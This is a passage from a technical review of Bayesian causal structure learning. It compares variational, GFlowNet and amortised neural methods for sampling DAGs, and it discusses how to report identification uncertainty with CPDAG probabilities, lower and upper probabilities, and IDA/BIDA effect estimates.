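| Graph | Posterior | Independent directions |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A→C→B | 1/3 | 2/9 |
| A←C→B | 1/3 | 4/9 |
| A←C←B | 1/3 | 2/9 |
| A→C←B | 0 | 1/9 |

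The approximation gives the collider a probability of 1/9, although the data exclude it, and gives the fork too much probability. It also mixes up the two kinds of uncertainty. In the true posterior, the equivalence class is certain and there are 1.58 bits of uncertainty within it. The approximation has 0.50 bits of uncertainty about the class and 1.33 bits within classes, so it wrongly suggests that more observations would help.

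Some models also treat the two directions of an edge as independent, so a draw may have no arrow between A and C, or one in each direction. Only 30% of draws then belong to the class.

The damage depends on how one trains the model. Variational methods choose the parameters $\phi$ of an approximating distribution $q_\phi$ to maximise the evidence lower bound (ELBO):

$$\mathbb{E}_{q_\phi(G)}[\log p(D\mid G)] - \mathrm{KL}\bigl(q_\phi(G)\,\|\,p(G)\bigr) \;=\; \log p(D) - \mathrm{KL}\bigl(q_\phi(G)\,\|\,p(G\mid D)\bigr)$$

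The left side rewards graphs that fit the data and penalises departures from the prior. The right side shows that maximising the bound brings $q_\phi$ closer to the posterior. The last divergence is infinite if $q_\phi$ gives any probability to a graph that the posterior excludes, so a model with independent directions must give the collider zero probability. Its best option is to fix one edge, say C→B, and split the other evenly between its two directions. It then gives no probability to one of the three graphs, and gives C→B probability 1 instead of 2/3. If all arrows are independent, the model can give probability to only one graph.

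### Orderings and triangular matrices

In an ordering with causes first, every arrow points forwards, so the matrix of slopes has non-zero entries on only one side of its diagonal. Cundy, Grover and Ermon (2021), in *BCD Nets*, use this to generate linear Gaussian models that can never contain a cycle. They write the matrix of slopes as

$$W = P L P^{\top}$$

where $L$ is a triangular matrix of slopes and $P$ is a permutation matrix that assigns the variables to places in the ordering. The method takes a data set and a prior, maximises the ELBO, and returns a distribution over orderings, slopes and noise variances. It needs no cycle penalty.

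A permutation is discrete, so it has no gradient. BCD Nets starts from a table of scores for putting each variable in each place, adds random noise, exponentiates the scores, and rescales the rows and columns in turn until each sums to 1. The last two steps, called the Sinkhorn operator, give a smooth approximation to a permutation. For example, if there are two variables, with a score of 2 for putting X first and 0 for the other three entries, the result without noise puts X first with weight 0.73. Dividing the scores by a temperature of 0.5 raises this weight to 0.88, and at a temperature of 0.1 it is almost 1. BCD Nets uses the nearest exact permutation to evaluate the model and the smooth version to compute gradients.

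The ordering and the slopes have to depend on each other. In an earlier example, X→Y with slope 1 and Y→X with slope ½ produced the same data. If a model drew the direction and the slope independently, half its draws would combine a direction with the wrong slope. BCD Nets therefore draws the slopes and variances first and feeds them to a neural network that outputs the scores for the ordering. When the noise variances may differ, it draws the slopes with a normalising flow, an invertible network that turns simple random numbers into draws from a complicated distribution whose density it can compute. In a test with 32 variables, making the ordering independent of the slopes raised the SHD from 11 to around 30.

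Cundy and colleagues tested BCD Nets on simulated data with 100 observations. With 64 variables, an average degree of 2 and Gaussian noise, BCD Nets had an SHD of 59, compared with 205 for GOLEM, which searches for a single best-fitting graph. Gadget, the sampler described earlier, did about as well as BCD Nets when run for 300,000 steps, but had done worse with 50,000 steps in an earlier version of the paper. As in the DiBS simulations, equal noise variances made the whole DAG identifiable, so these results provide little information about identification uncertainty. BCD Nets' advantage over other methods shrank with more data, possibly because a sharply peaked posterior makes the optimisation harder.

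BCD Nets handles only linear mechanisms. *BayesDAG* (Annadani, Pawlowski and colleagues, 2023) extended the idea to neural networks and simplified the ordering. Each variable gets one number, its potential, and arrows may run only from higher to lower potentials. If C has potential 1.2, A has 0.3 and B has −0.5, the permitted arrows are C→A, C→B and A→B. A matrix of zeros and ones selects which permitted arrows are present, and selecting only C→A and C→B gives the fork.

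BayesDAG alternates between two steps:

1. It updates the potentials and the parameters of the mechanisms by stochastic gradient MCMC, which follows a gradient estimated from part of the data and adds random noise.
2. It updates a neural network that takes the potentials and outputs a probability for each arrow, using the ELBO.

The output is a set of sampled potentials and mechanism parameters, from which one can draw any number of DAGs. Given the potentials, the arrows are drawn independently. Suppose A and B are almost copies of each other and C depends on one of them, but the data don't determine which. For the ordering A, B, C, the posterior gives probability ½ to A→C alone and ½ to B→C alone. Independent draws would include both arrows a quarter of the time and neither arrow a quarter of the time. Annadani and colleagues list this independence as a limitation.

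On linear models with five variables and 500 observations, BayesDAG came closer to the exact posteriors than DiBS or DDS (another method based on orderings), but results against BCD Nets were mixed. The bootstrap with GES also did very well. On nonlinear data with 70 variables, where no exact posterior was available, BayesDAG had an expected SHD of 144, compared with 217 for BCD Nets and 356 for the bootstrap. DiBS was too slow to run at this size.

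BayesDAG's published code can also hide uncertainty. *Effective Bayesian Causal Inference via Structural Marginalisation and Autoregressive Orders* (2024) notes that the program runs several chains but evaluates only the best one. If the chains settle on different orderings, this leaves out the uncertainty about which of those orderings is right.

Later work reuses the same construction. *Scalable Variational Causal Discovery Unconstrained by Acyclicity* (2024) combines a matrix of possible arrows with a priority score for each variable, and trains both with the ELBO. Chikahara generalises DDS to draw the mean graph and the variance graph from one ordering. In TOBAC, Tran and colleagues take the ordering from a separate algorithm and run DiBS only on the arrows that fit it. This makes inference easier, but fixing a single ordering removes most of the uncertainty about the arrows' directions.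 Given the ordering A, C, B, TOBAC could return the chain A→C→B but neither of the two graphs equivalent to it.

Methods that learn the ordering can still have the same bias as order MCMC, because BCD Nets gives all orderings the same prior probability and BayesDAG gives all potentials the same prior. BCD Nets also uses a horseshoe prior for the slopes, which has a sharp peak at zero and long tails. This prior isn't score equivalent, so it can favour a direction without evidence.

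### Arrows that depend on one another

Instead of learning an ordering, a model can decide on the arrows one after another and take earlier decisions into account. Annadani, Rothfuss and colleagues (2021), in *Variational Causal Networks* (VCN), factorise the distribution as

$$q_\phi(G) = \prod_{k=1}^{d(d-1)} q_\phi(a_k \mid a_1,\dots,a_{k-1})$$

where each $a_k$ is 1 if a particular arrow is present and 0 otherwise. An LSTM, a neural network that processes sequences, outputs each probability from the preceding choices. This can reproduce the class of three exactly. The model includes A→C with probability 1/3. If it does, it must then include C→B. If it doesn't, it includes C→A and chooses between C→B and B→C with equal probability. The collider never appears.

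VCN trains its network on a data set by maximising the ELBO with the BGe score. The trained network can generate any number of graphs, but nothing in it prevents cycles, so VCN needs a penalty like the one in DiBS. VCN also estimates gradients with the noisy score-function method, using 1,000 graphs at each step, and Annadani and colleagues expected this to limit its use on larger systems.

For systems with up to four variables and ten observations, VCN came much closer to the exact posterior than a model with independent arrows did. On simulated gene data with ten genes and ten observations, VCN's AUROC was 0.519, only slightly better than guessing. The model with independent arrows scored 0.489, and a bootstrap with LiNGAM scored 0.689. The true gene network may contain feedback, which all these methods rule out.

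In August 2026, Zinage (2026), in *SVI-DAG*, combined dependent arrows with learned orderings. Part of the motive is that a non-agentic "Scientist AI", a proposed kind of AI system for making reliable predictions, would need to represent uncertainty about causal theories. SVI-DAG takes observations and prior beliefs about each arrow, and generates a graph in three steps:

1. It picks a set of potentials, which determines the permitted arrows as in BayesDAG.
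2. A normalising flow turns random noise and these potentials into one number $\gamma_{ij}$ for each possible arrow.
3. Each permitted arrow is present with probability $\sigma(\gamma_{ij})$.

The flow can make the numbers depend on one another. In the example with two near-copies, it can give A→C a high number whenever it gives B→C a low one, and vice versa. SVI-DAG trains the flow and the distribution of the mechanism parameters with the ELBO. Because this objective tends to concentrate the learned distribution on one peak, SVI-DAG represents the potentials by particles and moves them with SVGD, which DiBS also uses. Its kernel compares the orderings implied by the potentials, not the raw potentials, so the repulsion between particles depends only on their orderings.

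On simulated data with 25 and 50 variables, SVI-DAG's arrow probabilities had lower squared error than those of its five competitors for most sample sizes. The results on the protein data were much less clear. The table compares individual arrows with the 18 in the accepted network. The Brier score is the mean squared error of the arrow probabilities. F1 combines the share of true arrows found with the share of reported arrows that are true.

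| Method | Brier score | Expected SHD | Expected F1 (%) | AUROC (%) | Seconds per run |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| SVI-DAG | 0.185 | 25.7 | 29.0 | 58.2 | 134 |
| ProDAG | 0.159 | 19.7 | 14.3 | 53.0 | 100 |
| BayesDAG | 0.174 | 28.7 | 26.8 | 62.2 | 267 |
| DDS | 0.168 | 24.6 | 23.2 | 51.4 | 65 |
| BCD Nets | 0.153 | 20.9 | 10.8 | 55.9 | 151 |
| DiBS | 0.180 | 40.7 | 27.8 | 65.6 | 6 |

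Lower values are better for the Brier score and SHD, and higher values are better for F1 and AUROC. SVI-DAG leads only on F1 and has the worst Brier score. DiBS and BCD Nets are the oldest methods here, yet DiBS has the highest AUROC and is by far the fastest. Reporting no arrows would give an SHD of 18, better than any of the six methods, and a Brier score of 0.164, better than four of them. When Zinage compared CPDAGs instead, SVI-DAG led only on AUROC, with 70.2 against 68.9 for DDS, a difference smaller than the standard error of either figure.

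Another experiment measured the share of graphs in the true equivalence class to which each version of SVI-DAG gave some probability. On linear systems with ten variables and ten arrows, the full method averaged 6%. Replacing the SVGD particles with a single Gaussian left the share almost unchanged, at 5%. Removing the flow reduced it to zero. Modelling dependence between arrows therefore helps, but the full method still misses 94% of the equivalent graphs on average, so it greatly understates identification uncertainty.

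Zinage also tested how SVI-DAG responds to prior beliefs about two variables, using 1,000 observations from $x_1 \to x_2$. In the linear Gaussian case, a neutral prior gave a balanced posterior, while a prior that strongly favoured the wrong direction gave that direction a posterior probability of 84.7%. This is broadly right, because the data can't correct such a prior, although an exact analysis with a score-equivalent prior would have given about 98%.

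In the nonlinear case, observations can identify the arrow's direction, but the same wrong prior led SVI-DAG to assign 86.4% probability to the graph with no arrow. The prior made that graph only about 55 times as probable as the true one, a preference that a thousand observations of clearly dependent variables would normally outweigh. Either the simulated effect was very weak or the approximation was poor.

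Dependence between arrows can also come from the structure of the graph. *Amortized Bayesian Causal Discovery of Extended Factor Graphs* (2026) lets variables affect one another only through a limited number of factors. If A and B feed into a factor that affects C and D, the graph has all four arrows from A and B to C and D. This narrows the search considerably, but a graph that needs more factors than the model allows gets zero probability.

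### GFlowNets: adding one arrow at a time

A generative flow network, or GFlowNet, also builds a graph step by step. It starts with no arrows, and at each step a neural network either adds an arrow or stops. Masking out every arrow that would close a cycle guarantees a DAG. The network is trained to generate each finished graph with probability proportional to a reward, here the graph's unnormalised posterior probability $R(G) = p(G)\,p(D\mid G)$.

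DAG-GFlowNet, which Deleu and colleagues introduced in 2022, trains the network to satisfy a balance condition. If $G'$ is $G$ with one more arrow, then

$$R(G)\,\frac{P(G'\mid G)}{P(\mathrm{stop}\mid G)} \;=\; R(G')\,\frac{P_B(G\mid G')}{P(\mathrm{stop}\mid G')}$$

Here $P(G' \mid G)$ is the probability of adding that arrow, and $P(\mathrm{stop}\mid G)$ is the probability of stopping at $G$. The backward probability $P_B(G\mid G')$ is the probability of getting $G$ when one arrow is removed from $G'$. Usually, each arrow in $G'$ is equally likely to be removed.

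To see why this works, let $F(G) = R(G)/P(\mathrm{stop}\mid G)$. The condition becomes $F(G)\,P(G'\mid G) = F(G')\,P_B(G\mid G')$. Summing over all graphs $G$ that lead to $G'$ in one step gives $\sum_G F(G)\,P(G'\mid G) = F(G')$, because the backward probabilities sum to 1. The probability of passing through each graph satisfies the same recursion, so $F$ is proportional to it. The probability of finishing at $G$ is then proportional to $F(G)\,P(\mathrm{stop}\mid G) = R(G)$, and we never need to compute the sum over all graphs.

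For the class of three, with negligible rewards for all other graphs, the condition gives these probabilities:

| First arrow | Probability | Second arrow |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A→C | 1/6 | C→B |
| B→C | 1/6 | C→A |
| C→A | 1/3 | C→B or B→C, ½ each |
| C→B | 1/3 | C→A or A→C, ½ each |

The chain A→C→B appears with probability 1/6 + 1/3 × 1/2 = 1/3, as does each of the other two graphs. The collider never appears, because a network that has added A→C doesn't add B→C. The backward probabilities account for the different ways of building the same graph, so there is no ordering bias.

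In training, DAG-GFlowNet samples steps and minimises the squared difference between the logarithms of the two sides. Each step changes the parents of only one variable, so the ratio of the rewards depends only on that variable's factor in the score, as in structure MCMC. Unlike structure MCMC, the network can easily pass through a badly fitting graph, because it doesn't have to stop there. But it must learn to stop there very rarely. In the earlier example of two variables with slope 1, the graph without an arrow was about $10^{15}$ times less probable than X→Y after 100 cases, so the network must almost always continue from it.

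The guarantee holds only if the balance condition is met at every possible step, but the training error covers only the sampled steps. If the network never builds some plausible graph, that graph adds nothing to the error, so a small error doesn't show that the network has found every plausible equivalence class, or every member of a large one.

DAG-GFlowNet takes a score such as BGe and returns a sampler of graphs. Tran and colleagues note that it can use both observational and interventional data. It requires a marginal likelihood that can be computed, and two later methods avoid this requirement by also inferring the mechanism parameters. VBG (Nishikawa-Toomey and colleagues, 2022) alternates between training a GFlowNet for the graph and updating a variational distribution over the parameters of a linear Gaussian model. JSP-GFN (Deleu and colleagues, 2023) uses a single GFlowNet that first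 builds the graph and then draws the parameters, with a balance condition that covers both. Its mechanisms can be neural networks, but errors in the parameter distribution can also distort the graph probabilities. Zinage's 2026 comparison didn't include any GFlowNets, so it doesn't show how they perform against the newer methods.

### Networks trained on simulated data sets

All the methods so far start again for each data set. An amortised method instead trains one network on many simulated data sets, and the network can then produce a posterior for a new data set almost at once. Lorch and colleagues introduced one such method, AVICI, in 2022, after DiBS. Dhir, Ashman and colleagues developed a later version, the Bayesian Causal Neural Process (BCNP), in *A Meta-Learning Approach to Bayesian Causal Discovery* (2024).

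To create a training example, a simulator draws a graph $G$ from a prior, draws mechanisms for it, and generates a data set $D$. The network sees only $D$ and has to predict $G$. BCNP's training objective is

$$\max_\phi\; \mathbb{E}_{p(G)}\,\mathbb{E}_{p(D\mid G)}\bigl[\log q_\phi(G\mid D)\bigr]$$

This is highest when $q_\phi(G \mid D)$ equals the simulator's own posterior. The method doesn't require computing a marginal likelihood, because the network learns from examples how often each graph occurs with each kind of data.

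So the network can only learn to divide probability within an equivalence class as its simulator does. Suppose X→Y produced 69% of the simulated data sets with a certain distribution, and Y→X produced the other 31%. If the network gives X→Y probability $q$, its average score on these data sets is $0.69\log q + 0.31\log(1-q)$, which is highest at $q = 0.69$. An earlier section derived the same figure for standard normal slopes and exponential variances, where it reflected only the analyst's choice of priors. A network trained on that simulator would give X→Y probability 0.69 on real data too, and more training would only bring its output closer to that number.

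Simulators commonly draw a graph by putting the variables in random order and including each forward arrow with a fixed probability. This introduces the same ordering bias, and a well-trained network reproduces it. If the simulator gives every noise term the same variance, the network can learn to infer arrow directions from the variables' variances, which is misleading for real variables with arbitrary units.

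AVICI and BCNP both process the data with a transformer, a network that lets each element of its input draw on the others. The transformer alternates between comparing cases and comparing variables. Reordering the cases has no effect on the output, and reordering the variables only reorders the output to match. The methods differ mainly in what they output. AVICI returns a separate probability for each arrow, while BCNP returns a distribution over orderings and triangular matrices, so all its samples are DAGs. CSIvA, another method from 2022, predicts the arrows one after another, like VCN, but its answer can depend on the order of the variables.

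Dhir and colleagues tested all three on pairs of linear Gaussian variables, scaled to the same variance. X→Y and Y→X should each have probability ½. They drew 500 graphs from each method for each of 100 data sets:

| Graph | Correct | AVICI | CSIvA | BCNP |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No arrow | 0 | 0.32 | 0.00 | 0.01 |
| X→Y | 0.50 | 0.26 | 0.49 | 0.50 |
| Y→X | 0.50 | 0.23 | 0.51 | 0.49 |
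| Both arrows | 0 | 0.19 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

Half of AVICI's graphs are impossible, because they leave out an arrow between clearly correlated variables or contain a cycle. If each arrow were included independently with probability ½, every row would be 0.25. AVICI's arrow probabilities are lower than ½, about 0.45 for X→Y and 0.42 for Y→X, even though exactly one of the two arrows must be present. Dhir and colleagues explain that AVICI's penalty for cycles acts directly on the arrow probabilities and biases them.

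BCNP passes this test, but after sampling an ordering, it samples the arrows independently of one another, as BayesDAG does. It can therefore still misrepresent uncertainty about which of two nearly identical variables is a parent of a third.

For larger systems, Dhir and colleagues simulated 20 variables with about 60 arrows and three kinds of mechanism. They also used ten data sets from SynTReN, a separate simulator of gene expression, with 20 genes and 500 observations each. The figures are AUROCs for individual arrows:

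| Method | Linear | Neural networks | Gaussian processes | SynTReN |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| DiBS | 0.40 | 0.64 | 0.67 | 0.81 |
| BayesDAG | 0.51 | 0.58 | 0.66 | 0.52 |
| CSIvA | 0.49 | 0.50 | 0.49 | 0.37 |
| AVICI | 0.83 | 0.79 | 0.71 | 0.66 |
| BCNP, trained on all three kinds | 0.86 | 0.83 | 0.77 | 0.84 |

In the first three columns, the networks had been trained on many data sets from the same simulator as the test data, an advantage DiBS and BayesDAG didn't have. Dhir and colleagues also chose mechanisms that are hard for methods like DiBS and BayesDAG. On all three kinds of simulated data, these two methods gave the true graph a lower log probability than it would get if every possible arrow had probability 0.16, the share of possible arrows that are present.

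On the SynTReN data, which came from outside the training simulator, AVICI did much worse than DiBS, and BCNP's lead over DiBS shrank to 0.03, with a standard error of 0.02 on each method's score. The ranking of BayesDAG and DiBS also depends on who runs them. On five SynTReN data sets, Annadani and colleagues had reported an expected SHD of 34 for BayesDAG and 46 for DiBS, whereas Dhir and colleagues got 99 for BayesDAG and 60 for DiBS.

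A larger network and more training examples can bring BCNP's output closer to its simulator's posterior, but if the real system differs from the simulated ones, the analyst has to change the simulator. One way is to train on a mixture of mechanisms, which reduced accuracy on any single kind only slightly in Dhir and colleagues' tests. However, when two graphs are in the same equivalence class, the analyst cannot use real observations to check whether the simulator divides probability between them correctly.

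## Reporting graphs and causal effects under both kinds of uncertainty

The methods described so far produce a distribution over graphs, usually as a set of sampled graphs. There are too many samples to inspect individually, so analysts report a summary, most often a table with one probability per arrow. Such a table can hide whether more observations would reduce the uncertainty. Lower and upper probabilities show this, and they also work for the sizes of causal effects.

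### What an arrow probability of one half can mean

Suppose the table gives A→C a probability of 0.5. Any of these posteriors over graphs on A, C and B would produce that number:

| Posterior | A→C | C→A | A and C not adjacent | Finite-sample uncertainty (bits) | Identification uncertainty (bits) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Half A→C←B, half no arrows | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | 1 | 0 |
| Half A→C, half C→A, with B unconnected | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
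| Half A→C←B, half C→A←B | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

In the top row, it is uncertain whether the arrow exists, and more observations would resolve this. In the middle row, the arrow certainly exists, but no number of observations can determine its direction. Reporting the probability of the reverse arrow distinguishes these two rows, but it doesn't distinguish the middle row from the bottom one, where the direction is also uncertain. In the bottom row, each possible collider implies a direction, and enough data would show which collider is right.

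To separate all these cases, it is enough to report four probabilities for each pair of variables A and C, namely that the CPDAG contains A→C, C→A, an undirected edge between them, or no edge. In the middle row, the undirected edge has probability 1, and in the bottom row, each arrow has probability 0.5. One can estimate these probabilities by converting every sampled DAG to its CPDAG and computing the fraction of samples with each outcome.

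### Reducing the posterior to one graph

Many readers want a single graph. Take a posterior that gives 0.34 to the graph without arrows and 0.22 to each of A→C→B, A←C→B and A←C←B. The answer depends on the rule:

| Rule | Graph | Reason |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Most probable graph | No arrows | 0.34 is the largest probability of any graph |
| All arrows with probability above 0.5 | No arrows | C→A and C→B have 0.44 each, A→C and B→C have 0.22 each |
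| Smallest expected SHD | A←C→B | Expected SHD is 1.12, compared with 1.32 for no arrows and 1.34 for either chain |

The posterior gives probability 0.66 to C being connected to both other variables, yet two of the rules return an empty graph because the three equivalent graphs split that 0.66. Lee and colleagues prefer the expected-loss rule for related reasons. The most probable graph reflects only one peak of the posterior, and keeping the probable arrows may not give a DAG. If A→B→C, B→C→A and C→A→B each have probability 1/3, then A→B, B→C and C→A each have probability 2/3, and together they form a cycle.

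The expected-loss rule finds the right adjacencies in the example but picks directions that the data don't support. It chooses the fork because the fork is one reversal away from either chain, while the chains are two reversals from each other. A biologist who saw only this graph would conclude that C regulates A and B. Lee and colleagues' software also accepts losses such as the structural intervention distance, which counts wrong predictions about interventions instead of wrong arrows. With any loss, a rule that must return a DAG will still pick some direction. Applying the same rule to CPDAGs avoids this. A — C — B then has an expected distance of 0.68, compared with 1.32 for the empty graph, and the reader can see that the directions are undetermined.

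Printing several CPDAGs with their probabilities is better still. For the example posterior from the section on separating the two kinds of uncertainty, the complete list is A→C←B with 0.6, A — C — B with 0.3 and no edges with 0.1. This list loses no information if equivalent graphs are equally probable. *A Transformational Characterization of Equivalent Bayesian Network Structures* (2013) explains how to recover the probability of an arrow by summing over classes and counting how many members of each contain it.

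*A Bayesian Approach for Inferring Local Causal Structure in Gene Regulatory Networks* (2018) uses this kind of posterior on a large scale. The method computes the probability of each equivalence class on triplets of variables. Some classes imply a causal claim, so their probabilities translate into probabilities of causal claims. With 50 variables at once, however, every class may have a tiny probability, and a list of classes is as hard to read as the original sample. Reporting the four numbers per pair is then more practical.

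### Lower and upper probabilities

In the example posterior, 0.1 of the 0.7 probability of A→C comes from weighting the three members of A — C — B equally, and observations can't change these relative weights. Giacomini and Kitagawa allow every possible prior for such weights, keep a single prior for everything else, and report the lowest and highest posterior probability that a statement can get.

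Finding these two numbers doesn't require going through the priors. Let $\phi$ be the distribution of the data, as before, and let $IS(\phi)$ be its identified set, which contains all the structures that could produce $\phi$. Let $S$ be the set of structures for which the statement is true. Giacomini and Kitagawa prove that

$$P_{\text{lower}}(S) = P\bigl(IS(\phi) \subseteq S \mid D\bigr), \qquad P_{\text{upper}}(S) = P\bigl(IS(\phi) \cap S \neq \emptyset \mid D\bigr)$$

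The statement is least probable under a prior that puts all its weight on structures for which the statement is false, which is possible for every $\phi$ except those where the statement is true of the whole identified set. The upper probability comes from a prior that puts all its weight on structures for which the statement is true, wherever the identified set contains any.

Their result applies to set-identified models in general, and for causal graphs it takes a simple form. In a linear Gaussian model with faithfulness, the graphs that can produce $\phi$ are the members of one equivalence class. The lower probability is therefore the total probability of the classes in which the statement is true of every member, and the upper probability is the total for classes in which it is true of at least one. In the example posterior:

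| Statement | A→C←B (0.6) | A — C — B (0.3) | No arrows (0.1) | Lower | Equal weights | Upper |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A causes C directly | true | true of 1 in 3 | false | 0.6 | 0.7 | 0.9 |
| C causes B directly | false | true of 2 in 3 | false | 0 | 0.2 | 0.3 |
| C directly causes at least one of A and B | false | true of all 3 | false | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.3 |

The width of the interval shows how much the probability depends on the weights within classes. For "A causes C directly", the width is 0.3. For the statement in the last row, the width is zero, even though C→A and C→B each have a lower bound of 0. The weights don't matter there because every member of the class has at least one arrow leaving C. An analyst therefore can't work out the bounds for a combined statement from the bounds for its parts, and has to compute them from the classes.

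The four numbers from the CPDAGs are enough to bound the probability of a single arrow. The lower probability of A→C is the probability that the CPDAG contains that arrow, and the upper probability adds the probability of an undirected edge between A and C. These bounds hold because every undirected edge in a CPDAG points each way in at least one member of the equivalence class.

More data can widen the interval for A→C. It grows from 0.6–0.9 to 0–1 if further observations confirm A — C — B, while both bounds become 1 if they confirm the collider A→C←B.

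These bounds account for any choice of weights within classes, but they still depend on the prior over classes. With a uniform prior over classes instead of over DAGs, the three class probabilities would be 0.75, 0.125 and 0.125, as calculated earlier, and the range for A→C would be 0.75 to 0.875. Giacomini and Kitagawa accept this dependence because it fades as data accumulate.

The faithfulness assumption matters much more. If effects can cancel exactly, a model with the variables in the order C, A, B can produce any Gaussian distribution, and in that order A can't cause C. If an analyst also allowed every prior over such cancellations, the lower probability of A→C would be 0, whatever the data.

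### The dispute over a single prior

One argument for a single prior is that decisions need one. Suppose a company should test a drug that acts on C only if the probability that C causes B is above 0.1. With equal weights, that probability is 0.2, so the company should run the test. The interval from 0 to 0.3 includes values on both sides of the threshold, so it doesn't settle the decision. A cautious company could act on the least favourable prior, but then it would never test the drug, even if every other prior in the class implied that the drug should work.

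Allowing every prior also discards real knowledge. For example, a biologist may know that A is a receptor on the cell surface and C an enzyme inside the cell, which makes C→A implausible. *Probabilistic Modelling is Sufficient for Causal Inference* (the 2025 position paper) argues for putting all such assumptions into one joint distribution over the observed system and the system after the intervention, which gives one answer to every causal question. Giacomini and Kitagawa write that the ordinary posterior is valid if one can justify a prior on structures given $\phi$, and that their approach is for cases where no credible prior of this kind is available.

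The main argument against a single prior is that, even with a lot of data, it can produce credible sets that exclude values the data do not rule out. Moon and Schorfheide (2012), in *Bayesian and Frequentist Inference in Partially Identified Models*, compared Bayesian credible sets, which contain the parameter with a stated posterior probability, with frequentist confidence sets, which contain it in a stated share of repeated samples. When the parameter is not identifiable, a credible set made from the most probable values eventually leaves out part of the identified set (the values compatible with the distribution of the data), while the frequentist sets extend slightly beyond its edges.

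This can easily happen with graphs. If 40 variables are joined in a line, X₁ — X₂ — … — X₄₀, with no colliders, their equivalence class has 40 graphs, one for each choice of root. X₁ causes X₂ only if X₁ is the root. If the graphs have equal weights, X₁→X₂ has probability 1/40, or 0.025, so a 95% credible set for the effect of X₁ on X₂ is {0}, even with infinite data. If X₁ is the root, this set excludes the true effect in every sample.

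A Bayesian could answer that the set is wrong only one time in 40 if nature picks the root at random. That is a fair answer if the analyst believes the root is random, but the data cannot support that belief. The robust answer also has a weakness, because it gives the probability that X₁ causes X₂ a range from 0 to 1, which is correct but uninformative. Moon and Schorfheide recommend reporting the estimated identified set and information about the prior within it, together with the credible set.

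Giacomini and Kitagawa's alternative is a robust credible region, the smallest region that has at least the stated posterior probability under every allowed prior. This is also the smallest region that contains the whole identified set with at least that probability. The example posterior shows how it differs from an ordinary credible set if we ignore uncertainty about slopes and assume that raising A by 1 raises B by 1 when A→C→B is the true graph and does nothing otherwise. With equal weights, the effect is 0 with probability 0.9, so {0} is a 90% credible set. But the identified set is {0} with probability only 0.7 and {0, 1} with probability 0.3, so the 90% robust region has to include both values. The mean effect is 0.1 with equal weights and can be anywhere from 0 to 0.3 under other allowed priors.

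The robust region has the right frequentist coverage in large samples if the identified set is convex, which for a single number means an interval. If the set is not convex, as is usual for effects from an equivalence class, the region covers the whole interval between the set's extremes. Here that interval would run from 0 to 1 and include 0.5, which no graph in the class produces, so for graphs it is better to list the separate values. *Microeconometrics with Partial Identification* (2020) describes several other Bayesian regions that also target the whole identified set and avoid the problem Moon and Schorfheide found.

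Giacomini and Kitagawa also propose measuring how much a single prior contributes. They divide the width of the ordinary credible region by the width of the robust one and subtract the result from 1. In the example, this gives 1 − 0/1 = 1, so all the apparent precision comes from the equal weights. In their study of monetary policy, every 90% robust region they reported included an effect of zero.

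The biologist might take a position in between and say only that A→C→B deserves at least half of its class's probability. The range for A→C then shrinks from 0.6–0.9 to 0.75–0.9. Lim (2026), in *Partially Identified Ambiguity*, shows that some restrictions of this kind cause problems when decisions are based on the worst case. In his example, a policy had an effect of −2 or 2 in a study, each with probability ½, and its effect in the target population is within 1 of its effect in the study. The analyst then adds the belief that the average effect in the target population is exactly 0.

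Before any data, the expected effect is 0 under every prior in the set. If data then reveal a study effect of −2, the worst case for the target population is −3. If they reveal an effect of 2, the worst case is 1. These worst cases average −1, so an analyst who plans to use the worst case after seeing the data values the policy less than one who evaluates it now. No single prior in the set gives both worst cases, because a prior that gives −3 after a study effect of −2 must give 3 after a study effect of 2 to average 0.

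Lim proves that this inconsistency disappears exactly when the set of priors allows a separate choice of prior within each identified set. Giacomini and Kitagawa's set meets this condition. For graphs, the biologist's restriction on one class also avoids the inconsistency, but a belief that links several classes, such as "A→C has a prior probability of ½ overall", may not.

### IDA: one class, several effects

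Analysts often care less about the graph than about how much B would change if they changed A. IDA, which Maathuis, Kalisch and Bühlmann introduced in 2009, answers this for linear Gaussian models:

1. Learn a CPDAG from the data, originally with the PC algorithm.
2. For each DAG in the class, look up the parents of the cause.
3. If the effect variable is one of these parents, the causal effect is 0. Otherwise, regress the effect variable on the cause and its parents, and take the slope of the cause.

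Including the parents removes the association that comes from common causes. IDA returns one number per DAG. For the Gaussian system in the opening section, where A, C and B have variances 1, 2 and 3, the results are:

| Graph | Effect of A on B | Effect of C on B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A→C→B | 1 | 1 |
| A←C→B | 0 | 1 |
| A←C←B | 0 | 0 |

The spread of these numbers shows the identification uncertainty. But as Pensar, Talvitie and colleagues (2020) point out in *A Bayesian Approach for Estimating Causal Effects from Observational Data*, IDA uses a single CPDAG, so it leaves out the uncertainty about the equivalence class.

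### BIDA: averaging over parent sets

Pensar and colleagues' method, Bayesian IDA or BIDA, averages over all DAGs. Step 3 of IDA uses only the parents of the cause, so all graphs in which the cause has the same parents give the same estimate. The average over graphs becomes an average over parent sets:

$$p(\tau_{ij} \mid D) = \sum_{S} p\bigl(\mathrm{pa}(i) = S \mid D\bigr)\; p(\tau_{ij} \mid D, S)$$

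Here $\tau_{ij}$ is the effect of variable $i$ on variable $j$. If $j$ is in the parent set $S$, the last factor is a spike at exactly 0. Otherwise, it is a bell-shaped t-distribution from a Bayesian regression. The example posterior gives these terms for the effect of C on B:

| Parents of C | Graphs | Probability | Estimated effect of C on B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A and B | A→C←B | 0.6 | exactly 0 |
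| B | A←C←B | 0.1 | exactly 0 |
| A | A→C→B | 0.1 | slope of C, adjusting for A |
| None | A←C→B, no arrows | 0.2 | slope of C, no adjustment |

The result assigns probability 0.7 to an effect of exactly zero and spreads the remaining 0.3 around the estimated slopes. The probability of zero effect should be 0.8, because C also has no effect on B in the graph without arrows. BIDA does not count that graph's probability towards zero because it uses only C's parents, and C has none in that graph.

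As the sample grows, the posterior narrows to the set of effects that IDA would return for the true class. With a score-equivalent posterior, each value's weight is the share of DAGs in that class that imply it. If the true class is A — C — B, the effect of C on B ends up as 1 with probability 2/3 and 0 with probability 1/3. *Bayesian causal inference in probit graphical models* (2020) describes the same average in two steps, averaging with equal weights within each class and then averaging across classes using their posterior probabilities.

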